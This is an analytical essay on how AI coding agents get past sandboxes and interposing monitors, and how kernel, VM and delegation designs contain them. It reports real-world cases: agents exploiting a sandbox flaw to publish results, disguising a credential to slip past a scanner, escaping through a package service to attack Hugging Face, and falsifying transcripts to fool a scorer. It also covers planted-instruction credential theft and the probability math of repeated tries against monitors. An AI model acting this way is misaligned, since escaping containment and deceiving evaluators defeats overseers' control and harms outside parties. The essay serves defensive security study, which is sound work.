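Most of the coding agents' sandboxes in these examples relied on the kernel for enforcement, and Cowork used a virtual machine. The indirect routes worked against both, so they are not specific to user-space interposition, and moving the check into the kernel does not close them. They depend on what the contained process shares with programs outside the sandbox and what those programs do with it.

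Putting a boundary around more of the agent closes some of these routes. If the whole Claude Code process runs in a container or virtual machine, its file tools, hooks and MCP servers come under the same restrictions as its shell commands. But Anthropic cautions that the agent can still alter any project it can write to, and can use any network access to leak data it can read. Commey's system leaked data this way in two of 74 attacks, its only failures. Both times the agent disguised a secret and sent it to an address the policy allowed, a leak through what Lampson called a legitimate channel.

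Under Anderson's second condition, an editor, git and Docker become part of an agent's containment if they act on its files or requests unchecked. Together they are far too large for anyone to verify. Cohen and colleagues recommend running such programs under the agent's own policy where possible and recording which files the agent wrote. ZTAC follows the first recommendation for programs it starts for the agent, but its restrictions don't apply when a developer later runs the project in an ordinary terminal.

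## Evidence that AI agents look for ways around a block

A gap in an interposer does no harm until something uses it. Commey's attacks were scripted and Trail of Bits was deliberately looking for flaws, so their results show only what an agent could do. Most of the evidence on whether agents look for workarounds without being told to comes from accounts that AI developers published in 2026.

A workaround is another way to reach the same end after a refusal. An agent may try one for three reasons. It may be persisting at its task and treating the refusal as an obstacle. It may be following instructions that an attacker planted in something it read. Or it may have an aim that conflicts with the operator's. Any of these can lead to the same action, so telling them apart depends on knowing the agent's task and, where possible, reading the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

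### Persistence at the assigned task

Anthropic mentions in passing that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task, but does not specify the model or the kind of sandbox. It also mentions a model that searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and another that recognized a benchmark and decrypted its answer key.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a sandbox restriction. This model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

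In one evaluation, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in it and then published the result. Earlier models had given up on that step. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already copied the method into their own entries.

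The model had received two conflicting instructions, so it had some excuse for ignoring the one about Slack, but not for breaking through the sandbox.

Another case is closer to user-space interposition. While working on a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and it tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing so to get around the scanner. These statements rule out the possibility that it tried something else and happened to avoid the check.

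OpenAI suspended access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged the missed actions to be of low severity, but one was a failed attempt to get into other employees' machines, which seems more serious than that. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

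### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part five days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed in August with longer accounts. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research.

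The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task identifies a flaw in a program, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it reduced their tendency to refuse such work and left out safeguards that its products have. The agents ran in isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to have no contact with one another. But they could install software through an internal package service that had internet access.

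Agents found flaws in the package service and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and some private data. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The package service played much the same role as the helper services Garfinkel described around Janus.

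Agents kept looking for other routes after one was blocked. In May, agents in training started leaving messages in the package service and reached the internet through it. In early July, after their activity caused an outage, OpenAI removed exposed credentials, blocked a known way to gain extra privileges and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. On July 8, agents in new evaluation runs regained internet access and set up another message board. They could not have learned how from the erased messages, although training may have prepared them. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their environment during one of the training runs used to produce the main model, and that training had reinforced this behavior.

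Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of the activity. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks before the incident, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An agent given an impossible task could pass only by cheating, and the agents rarely gave up.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flags without attacking the programs. They did not stop there, because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts, the records of what they had done, to check that they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

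OpenAI's first account described the agents as looking for solutions to the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked. It had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 of OpenAI's agents that joined the attack during the peak hour:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
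| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have more than one reason, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The two most common reasons were both about passing the test, which fits persistence better than a separate plan to harm Hugging Face.

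Many agents acknowledged that they were exceeding their task. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. Others called it unethical and refused to take part. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

After the incident, OpenAI withdrew the main model from research use, isolated its sandboxes further and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to more training and evaluation. It also began training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. In a later test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, so the incident is a poor guide to how often a product would do the same. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a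 day before the break-in, but it had improved that monitoring knowing what the agents had done.

### A second escape in September

The upgrades made after the July attack proved insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports another escape on September 20, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the network filtering and a kill switch failed.

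OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the model gained only limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links this change to the series of incidents. A central system can also stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

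OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new environment, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among their findings. Because these models were told to look for escapes, the results are evidence of skill but not of inclination. The July incident is evidence of both, since agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and in Hugging Face's systems without anyone asking them to attack either.

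### Instructions planted by an attacker

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's defenses by tricking a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prepared prompt. The prompt looked like routine setup work but included an instruction to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

Anthropic reports far lower success rates for planted instructions on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 percent of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. One likely reason is that the phishing prompt came from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the files and network addresses Claude could reach would have stopped the theft.

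The phishing exercise is strong evidence that an outsider can direct an agent, but Claude did not have to get past a block. The same is true of the Claude Cowork case, where the network rule allowed the upload to the attacker's account. An attacker could presumably tell an agent to keep trying after it is blocked, but neither case tests this.

The Hugging Face incident shows that planted instructions can come from another agent as well as from a human attacker. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it considered this unauthorized. Another agent then posted a "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from parties with no authority to give them.

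### Aims at odds with the operator's

Some agents in the July incident stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access for the group. Others risked their own chance of passing to run experiments whose results might help the group. Most of the group's projects were still attempts to fool the scorer, even though helping the group looks like a new aim.

Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them from small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not the people running the test, but a person reading a falsified transcript would still be misled.

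In one sense, these agents' aims conflicted with OpenAI's. OpenAI wanted to measure accurately what the models could do, whereas the agents were trying to get a passing score, even by cheating. OpenAI calls this behavior misaligned. But the accounts do not describe an agent that had escape as a goal in itself or a long-term plan unrelated to the test. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

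Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The reported problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. This evidence is less specific, because an agent can overstep its task through persistence alone, without trying to get around a block.

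The evidence is therefore strongest for persistence. It also shows that planted instructions can take over an agent's actions, but not that any agent got around a block to pursue a lasting goal of its own.

### Incidents without a barrier

Some widely reported incidents are not evidence that agents work around blocks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes agents that acted against real people and organizations during a hacking test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents did not have to get around a block, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do there.

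Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to systems during testing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that they had internet access by mistake and did not escape a sandbox. Most of the cases with a real barrier involved sandboxes and network rules. The credential scanner case is the only one in which an agent clearly disguised part of a request to get it past a software check, which is the situation that matters most for an interposer.

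### Who reports the cases, and how often they happen

Most of these accounts come from two companies that sell AI models and choose what to disclose. Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who suspected that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. The July incident is unlikely to have been a stunt, because Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and reported it before OpenAI had identified its agents as the cause.

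METR's investigation provides a limited outside check. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and the two organizations agreed on the questions. It did not cover the earlier activity in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It relied on one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the transcripts. Agents running that model had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model's account of the transcripts was misleading.

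The published cases also do not show how common workarounds are, because sessions in which an agent met a refusal and stopped are rarely reported. The nearest figure is for Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model to decide whether actions can go ahead without asking the user. Anthropic says that it catches roughly 83 percent of "overeager behaviors" before they execute, but this does not show how often such behavior occurs or how much of it follows a refusal.

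Human reviewers can also miss workarounds. Claude Code's users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless, but it gives little reason to expect that they would notice the rare request that is a workaround.

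## Which failures matter when the contained process can search

An agent's persistence makes some faults in an interposer matter much more than others. The agent runs into some faults during ordinary work, before any refusal. It runs into others when it tries an alternative after a refusal, and a few only if it deliberately tries to defeat the check and is skilled enough to do so.

### What it takes to meet each failure

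| Failure | Anderson's condition violated | What it takes | Would a well-meaning agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child process starts without the preloaded library | Always invoked | Ordinary work | Yes, probably without noticing |
| A rule misses another name for the same file or program | Always invoked | Ordinary work | Yes, for example by using a full path where the rule has a short name |
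| An allowed program runs code that the check never examines | Always invoked | Ordinary work | Yes, whenever it runs a test suite |
| A denylist omits a command that has the forbidden effect | Always invoked | Another try after a refusal | Yes, if it treats the refusal as a fault to work around |
| A helper program performs the forbidden action | Always invoked; small enough to verify | Another try after a refusal, sometimes ordinary work | Yes, if the helper is one of its usual tools |
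| Something changes between the check and the use | Always invoked | Deliberate expert effort | Very rarely |
| The program alters the monitor's memory or settings | Tamper-proof | Deliberate expert effort | Hardly ever |
| The monitor or sandbox has an undiscovered flaw | Small enough to verify | Deliberate expert effort | Not by accident, though persistent agents have found such flaws |

A check that runs on every command still violates Anderson's second condition if the command's effects escape it.

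Failures that ordinary work can trigger deserve attention first, because they do not depend on the agent's training or intentions. The K23 researchers accidentally switched off an interposer with their own test utility, and an agent running build tools could do the same. Limits enforced by the operating system, such as those Anthropic puts on Claude Code's sandboxed shell, do not have this weakness.

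Users also create such gaps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed a whole interpreter, which can run almost any command. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is on.

Failures that take a second try are common because agents normally solve problems by trying something else when one approach fails. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One agent met a login error partway through a task and searched the machine's settings for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Another reran a deployment with a preliminary check turned off after it had failed that check. In a later case, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish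 it on a public site; like the other two agents, it was trying to finish its task.

A race could happen by accident. For example, a build that runs many jobs at once might replace a link while an interposer is deciding whether to allow access through it. But this would break the policy only if the new link led to a forbidden file, which is unlikely unless someone arranges it.

The table ranks failures by how easily an agent encounters them, not by how much damage they do. Tampering can disable a monitor completely, while a missed name may expose a single file. A developer protecting something valuable has to consider both how easily a failure occurs and how much damage it does.

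### What a refusal does

Ordinary programs often handle refused calls badly. Besides the services that kept running with full administrative rights, Garfinkel found programs that ignored failures when they tried to lower their own resource limits or give up rights to an open file. He advises that interposers allow every call that reduces a program's privileges. If a policy has to refuse a change of user account, stopping the program is safer than letting it continue. The programs that retried a refused call forever did so because their developers had not anticipated the error they received.

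An agent can read an error message and make a new plan. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how 12 coding agents worked under limits enforced by Linux. The agents attempted 89 command-line tasks, three times each, at every level of restriction. Under the strictest policy, they had no administrative rights, could not write to system directories, and could reach only a fixed list of internet domains. Nobody told them about the policy, so each limit looked like an ordinary error.

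About a third of the runs with complete records (675 of 2,051) were blocked at least once. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network denials, although some may have been automatic retries by tools such as package installers. Runs with privilege denials averaged only 1.4 of them.

The agents rarely gave up. On the 82 tasks known to be solvable under the strictest policy, the share of runs that failed by stopping early rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent, while timeouts rose from 12.0 to 16.4 percent.

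Davidovich and colleagues also ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy and read all 200 transcripts. The median cost of a run was about three times the median without restrictions. They attributed 97 percent of the increase to workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source or finding substitute data.

These workarounds stayed within the policy, and many employers would be pleased with them. But looking for workarounds becomes a problem when the check has gaps, because an agent that knows only that something failed cannot tell whether the operator would welcome its next idea or forgot to forbid it.

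A refusal can also reveal that a check exists. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, put a filter between coding agents and a mock web service to block and log forbidden requests. After its first denials, one agent listed the running processes, and the filter was among them. The agent may only have been diagnosing the error, but it now had evidence of what was blocking its requests.

Developers try to influence what an agent does after a block through the wording of the refusal. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives Claude the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not work around the block. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard that similarly returns a short explanation and allows a fixed number of retries. In the design in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), running out of retries makes the block permanent and alerts a person, who receives the full interaction history.

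Explaining why an action was blocked helps an honest agent find a permitted way to do its job. It also limits the harm from a mistaken block, because the agent loses one attempt instead of the whole session. But the same explanation can make a workaround easier to find.

Garfinkel prefers, where possible, to avoid a refusal by giving the program a private copy of whatever it wants to change. The program can then edit its own version of a sensitive file, or behave as if it had administrative rights, without affecting the real system. An agent contained this way has no refusal to get around. The method suits files and settings better than actions meant to have an effect outside the sandbox. If a sandbox reported a message as sent without sending it, the agent would tell its user that the message had gone out.

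### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose that each try at getting past a check succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier tries. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

> 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per try | 3 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
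| 1% | 3.0% | 18.2% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 87.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A check that stops 99 percent of attempts is more likely than not to fail within 100 attempts, and almost certain to fail within 500. Software can make that many attempts quickly. Jarkko Sakkinen, a Linux developer who wrote a sandbox called Landstrip, worries less about how clever agents are than about how fast they react to their environment. He concludes that "races cannot exist" in a sandbox that treats the agent as an adversary.

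The formula describes some races reasonably well, but it is a poor model of a missing rule, because a denylist either blocks a given command every time or lets it through every time. Suppose the denylist on one machine in 100 omits a particular command. Averaged over all the machines, a single try of that command succeeds 1 percent of the time. A hundred tries also succeed on only 1 percent of the machines, but the formula predicts 63 percent.

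Trying different approaches helps an agent exploit a missing rule. The most thorough of the fragile denylists in the GitHub study still missed 200 commands that can read a file, so an agent might succeed on its second or third approach.

Tries can also affect one another. An agent improves its chances if it learns from each error, but not if it keeps returning to the same idea. The Gray Swan figures that Anthropic published allow a rough comparison, though they concern attacks on the model, not a wrapper. Based on the success rate for single attacks, the formula predicts 9.5 percent after 100 tries, but an adaptive attacker achieved only 5 to 6 percent. Some of the difference may be due to rounding, since a true single-attack rate of 0.055 percent would give 5.4 percent. The result may also be lower because some test cases resisted every attack.

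Detecting an agent's attempts can stop it before one succeeds. Claude Code's auto mode stops the model after three denials in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user how to proceed. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process. If each try independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 3 percent in three tries and 18 percent in 20.

The limit helps less when the check misses more actions. Anthropic tested auto mode on only 52 real actions, and it missed 17 percent of them. At that rate, at least one of three independent tries would get through 43 percent of the time. But most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misjudging whether the user had consented, and a model that makes this mistake once may well repeat it for the same request. So the real figure could be lower than 43 percent for some requests and much higher for others.

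A limit on tries per session also does not limit the total across sessions. A company that runs 1,000 sessions with three tries each allows 3,000 tries.

### Whether stacked wrappers multiply protection

A common response to an imperfect check is to add another. If two checks each miss 10 percent of forbidden actions and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1 percent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the exact joint miss rate for two layers that examine the same input:

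> p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates of the two layers, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. When ρ is 0, the joint miss rate is the product p₁p₂. If each layer misses 10 percent, a correlation of 0.5 raises the joint rate from 1 percent to 5.5 percent. The second layer then catches 45 percent of what the first misses, instead of the 90 percent it would catch if their misses were independent.

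Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and taking a majority vote of their outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson found that each version was very reliable on its own, but that multiple versions failed on the same test substantially more often than expected. Developers working separately can still have trouble with the same difficult cases.

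Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the assumption on checks for AI agents. The data contained 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One layer consisted of 174 rules that matched patterns in the text of an action, and four language models acted as judges. Typical pairs gave these results:

| Pair | Miss rate of each layer | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
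|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would give the same protection. If a judge referring an action to a person counts as a miss, any two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies brought no clear benefit.

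Improving one layer did not necessarily improve the stack. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by 20 percent, but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

These results support combining different kinds of check, with some reservations. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent. The rule layer missed 52.9 percent of 87 cases from areas the rules did not target, such as cloud identity and software supply chains. On another team's collection of risky commands, the pairs of rules and judges were only about midway between complete dependence and independence.

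The actions in the data also did not change in response to the checks. An agent that searches moves away from the actions a stack catches and may find ones that every layer misses. Yang warns that the figure of about two layers offers no assurance against an attack that targets those shared misses.

Adding a person to the stack may help little. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and each saw one approval prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, while auto mode blocked 937. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have missed 110. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but their refusal rate also fell with practice, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5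 percent after 50 or more prompts.

A developer can often predict which faults two user-space wrappers will share. If a program starts a child process with an empty environment, the child loads neither of two preloaded libraries. Two filters on command text both miss what a script does after it starts. Combining a text filter with a kernel rule about files is more useful, because the kernel rule does not depend on how the command was written.

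Auto mode applies the same idea to what each part can see. One part scans web pages and files for planted instructions before Claude reads them. A separate model judges Claude's actions without seeing that material or Claude's explanations, so text that has misled Claude cannot mislead the judge directly.

### Skill, good intent and partial protection

Races and tampering require rare skill, but that is a weaker reason to discount them now that people are not the only ones who can supply it. Watson's attacks on wrappers succeeded every time once he had written them, and OpenAI's long-running model took an hour to find a vulnerability in its sandbox. Still, nobody appears to have published a case of an agent winning a race against an interposer during ordinary work. An agent that can reach its goal with an unlisted command has little reason to attempt anything harder. Developers can reasonably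 fix missing rules and lost preload settings first, but they should not rely on the difficulty of a race to contain a capable agent.

Good intent might also seem to make the problem smaller, since a well-trained agent should stop when told. Dhuri's experiment gives this argument some support. Three agents worked with their permission prompts turned off and met three kinds of temptation behind the filter:

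- a refused request, with an older route nearby marked as not for use;
- an expired credential, with a more powerful one and a destructive administrative function within reach;
- an instruction planted in material that the agent had to read.

In 90 steps behind the filter, agents tried to cross a boundary only five times, and the filter blocked every attempt. OpenCode running a DeepSeek model made all five attempts in its 30 steps, and the other two agents made none in their combined 60 steps.

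In 45 runs without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service seven times, and the service refused three of them. Codex, which had attempted nothing forbidden with the filter in place, crossed a boundary in two of the runs without it. Dhuri ran each combination only once, and the runs without the filter also used a different instruction file, so the filter may not explain the difference.

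An agent also has to know that it has been told to stop. The agents that Davidovich and colleagues studied received ordinary error messages, which gave them no reason to think that anyone objected to their actions. A child process that starts without its interposer gets no message at all, so even a perfectly obedient agent can violate the policy without being refused.

A stronger argument for partial protection is that a wrapper that stops most unwanted actions can prevent a great deal of damage. Anthropic found evidence for this in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, 6.3 percent contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. Among those in auto mode, 2.4 percent did. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have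 differed in other ways, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode's check with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened it. The check's miss rate on the combined set of attacks, which included some Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12 to 7 percent.

The value of a partial check depends on the harm a missed action could do. If a wrapper stops 90 of an agent's 100 unwanted actions, the remaining ten may be tolerable when each one overwrites a file that has a backup, but not when any one of them could publish a company's passwords. The wrapper still makes a leak less likely, but the developer needs a barrier that does not depend on stopping each attempt separately.

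### When an alarm is worth more than a block

A wrapper can also report what it refuses. Repetition then works against the agent, because every further try is another chance for someone to notice. Suppose that each try gets through with probability p, and that with probability q it fails and sets off an alarm that ends the session. If tries are independent, the chance that the agent gets through before an alarm stops it, however long it continues, is:

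> p / (p + q)

With p at 1 percent and q at 10 percent, this chance is about 9 percent. Without the alarm, it rises toward 100 percent as the tries continue. Improving the block so that p falls to 0.5 percent would only double the number of tries needed to reach any given risk. An alarm that notices one try in ten therefore reduces the risk from a persistent agent more than a considerable improvement in the block does.

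OpenAI's credential scanner failed to block the agent, but its first refusal was good reason to pause the session. The monitor that OpenAI later built can pause a session, and the user can let the work continue after a false alarm.

An alarm is useful only if it is rare in legitimate work. In Davidovich and colleagues' experiment, a third of the restricted runs hit a block during ordinary tasks, so an operator who investigated every denial would soon stop paying attention. Auto mode blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions in Anthropic's test, but that rate would still produce about 40 false alarms in 10,000 ordinary actions. A refused attempt to read stored passwords or a series of different attempts at the same forbidden result is a better signal than a failed download.

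The alarm must also come in time, and its record must be stored where the agent cannot change it. If a single action would do all the damage, such as publishing a secret, an alarm helps only if a failed earlier attempt set it off, so the block matters more. The alarm matters more when the agent needs several steps to cause harm and a person or automatic monitor can stop it between them.

Neither works for a process the wrapper does not cover. A child process that has lost its preloaded library produces no refusals or alarms, so an operator cannot take a log without them as evidence that the agent followed the policy.

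## Moving enforcement to the kernel, a virtual machine or another host

A program that skips a preloaded library sends its request straight to a kernel that will grant it. The alternatives to user-space interposition either make that request fail or leave it nothing to reach. They meet Anderson's three conditions to different degrees:

| Alternative | Tamper-proof | Always invoked | Small enough to verify |
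|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation: a trusted process performs the operation | Yes, it is a separate process | Yes, the kernel refuses direct requests | The added code may be |
| Checks inside the kernel | Yes, barring a kernel flaw | For the operations the policy covers | No |
| gVisor: a second kernel in user space | Yes, barring a flaw in it | For every system call | No, but a flaw in it exposes less |
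| Virtual machine | Yes, barring a hypervisor flaw | For everything that leaves the machine | Depends on the devices it emulates |
| Removing a credential or the network | Nothing to tamper with | Nothing to check | Yes |

The first four rely on a large kernel or on a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, so none fully meets the third condition.

### Delegation

Under delegation, a trusted process performs the operation itself and hands back the result. Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004), in *Ostia*, described a sandbox built this way and compared it with the rebuilt Janus, which only approved or refused calls. When a program in Ostia tries to open a file, five things happen:

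1. The program makes the system call, and a small kernel module stops it.
2. The module passes control to a library in the program's own memory, which turns the call into a message to the trusted process.
3. The trusted process compares the request with the policy.
4. If the policy allows it, the trusted process opens the file and sends back the open descriptor.
5. The program reads and writes through that descriptor directly, at normal speed.

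The program can skip or overwrite the library in step 2, as it could with the interposers that failed earlier. Doing so gives it no extra access, because the kernel module blocks every direct request to open a file. Garfinkel and colleagues therefore do not include the library in the code that has to be trusted.

Delegation also removes the argument race. The trusted process checks and uses its own copy of the file name, which no thread of the contained program can change. Ostia could therefore run multithreaded programs, which Janus did not allow. Link races remain possible if the trusted process opens files unsafely, but it can follow the safe procedure every time, whereas Janus depended on each contained program to do so.

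Like Janus, Ostia has to keep records. It records the program's working directory and user identity. But the trusted process acts on its own record, so there is usually no second version that could differ from it. Threads that share a working directory are an exception, because each has its own trusted process and these processes have to keep their records in sync.

One operation that a process cannot delegate to another is replacing its current program with a new one, because the replacement has to happen inside the same process. Ostia's kernel module adds a system call to handle this case.

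The module has 200 lines of C, compared with 1,400 for the rebuilt Janus, and took a few days to write instead of many weeks. Each system also has roughly 3,000 lines of trusted user-space code. Garfinkel and colleagues considered the kernel part more important, because a bug there could expose the whole machine, while a bug in user space would generally only defeat the sandbox.

Plash, a Unix shell, delegates file access to a server without a special kernel module. It replaces the standard C library with a version that sends file requests to the server. The contained program runs under an account with almost no rights, in a directory tree that holds none of the user's files, so it can't open them with a direct system call. On current Linux, seccomp user notification supports the same design if the supervisor opens the file itself.

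### Checks inside the kernel

Kernel security hooks place the check next to the operation, whereas delegation moves the operation to the check. In the strictest designs, such as FreeBSD's MAC Framework, a single lock covers both the check and the operation. Hooks require changes to the operating system, and Watson notes that interposition grew out of a wish to avoid such changes. But by 2007 vendors had begun building frameworks for these hooks into their own kernels, including Linux, FreeBSD and Mac OS X.

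A kernel hook can reintroduce the race if it consults a process in user space, because the kernel cannot hold some of its locks while it waits for the answer. The kauth framework in NetBSD and Mac OS X allows such hooks. Watson concludes that integrated frameworks give developers the means to avoid races but do not prevent all of them.

Landlock lets a program use such hooks without an administrator's help. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that a program first lists the kinds of action it wants the kernel to restrict, such as writing files or connecting to a network port. It then adds rules that allow some of those actions, and applies the result to itself. The kernel refuses any listed action that no rule allows. The program cannot remove the restrictions afterwards, and its child processes inherit them.

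A Landlock file rule refers to an open directory instead of the text of a path, which avoids the problem of files with many names. Landlock also controls moves and links between directories, so a program cannot gain access to a file by moving or linking it into a directory with a more permissive rule. A contained process can debug another process only if that process is under at least the same restrictions.

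Landlock restricts only the kinds of action that the program lists and the running kernel supports. Its interface could not stop a program from truncating a file until version 3, or control UDP traffic until version 10. Salaün recommends dropping unsupported restrictions on older kernels, reasoning that some protection is better than none. That suits a document viewer protecting itself against bugs, but an operator containing an agent needs to know which restrictions were dropped, because the same policy blocks less on an older kernel.

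Seccomp filters are meant only to limit the system calls a program can make, which reduces the amount of kernel code in which it could find a flaw. The Linux kernel documentation states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and leaves rules about files and information to other mechanisms.

Linux namespaces give a process its own view of the machine, with its own file tree, process list or network. If a file is missing from that view, the process has no path it can use to open it. Salaün points out that namespaces were not designed for access control and can expose more of the kernel. Any process can ordinarily create a user namespace, which gives it full administrative rights within that namespace and lets it run kernel code it otherwise could not. Landlock can now restrict this too.

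The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt, in which the kernel enforces a profile of permitted operations. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, Chrome and Apple's applications also use it.

### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor runs in user space and still contains hostile programs, so the place where code runs cannot be the whole explanation for why wrappers fail. gVisor's developers describe it as an application kernel. The contained program treats it as Linux, while the real kernel, called the host kernel, treats it as an ordinary program. Its central component, the Sentry, reimplements Linux's system calls, file systems, memory management and networking.

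When a contained program requests its own process number, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and returns it without sending a request to the host kernel. If the program waits for data from another contained program, the Sentry may send the host kernel its own request to pause the waiting program, using arguments that the Sentry sets.

A wrapper checks a request and then lets the kernel carry it out. gVisor's *Security Model* identifies two weaknesses in this design. Every call the wrapper allows still goes to the host kernel, so the program can reach any flaws in the code that handles those calls. The kernel may also read different arguments from those the wrapper checked, unless the wrapper forbids threads. gVisor avoids both weaknesses because it never forwards a call to the host kernel, even when it has used the same tracing facility as a wrapper.

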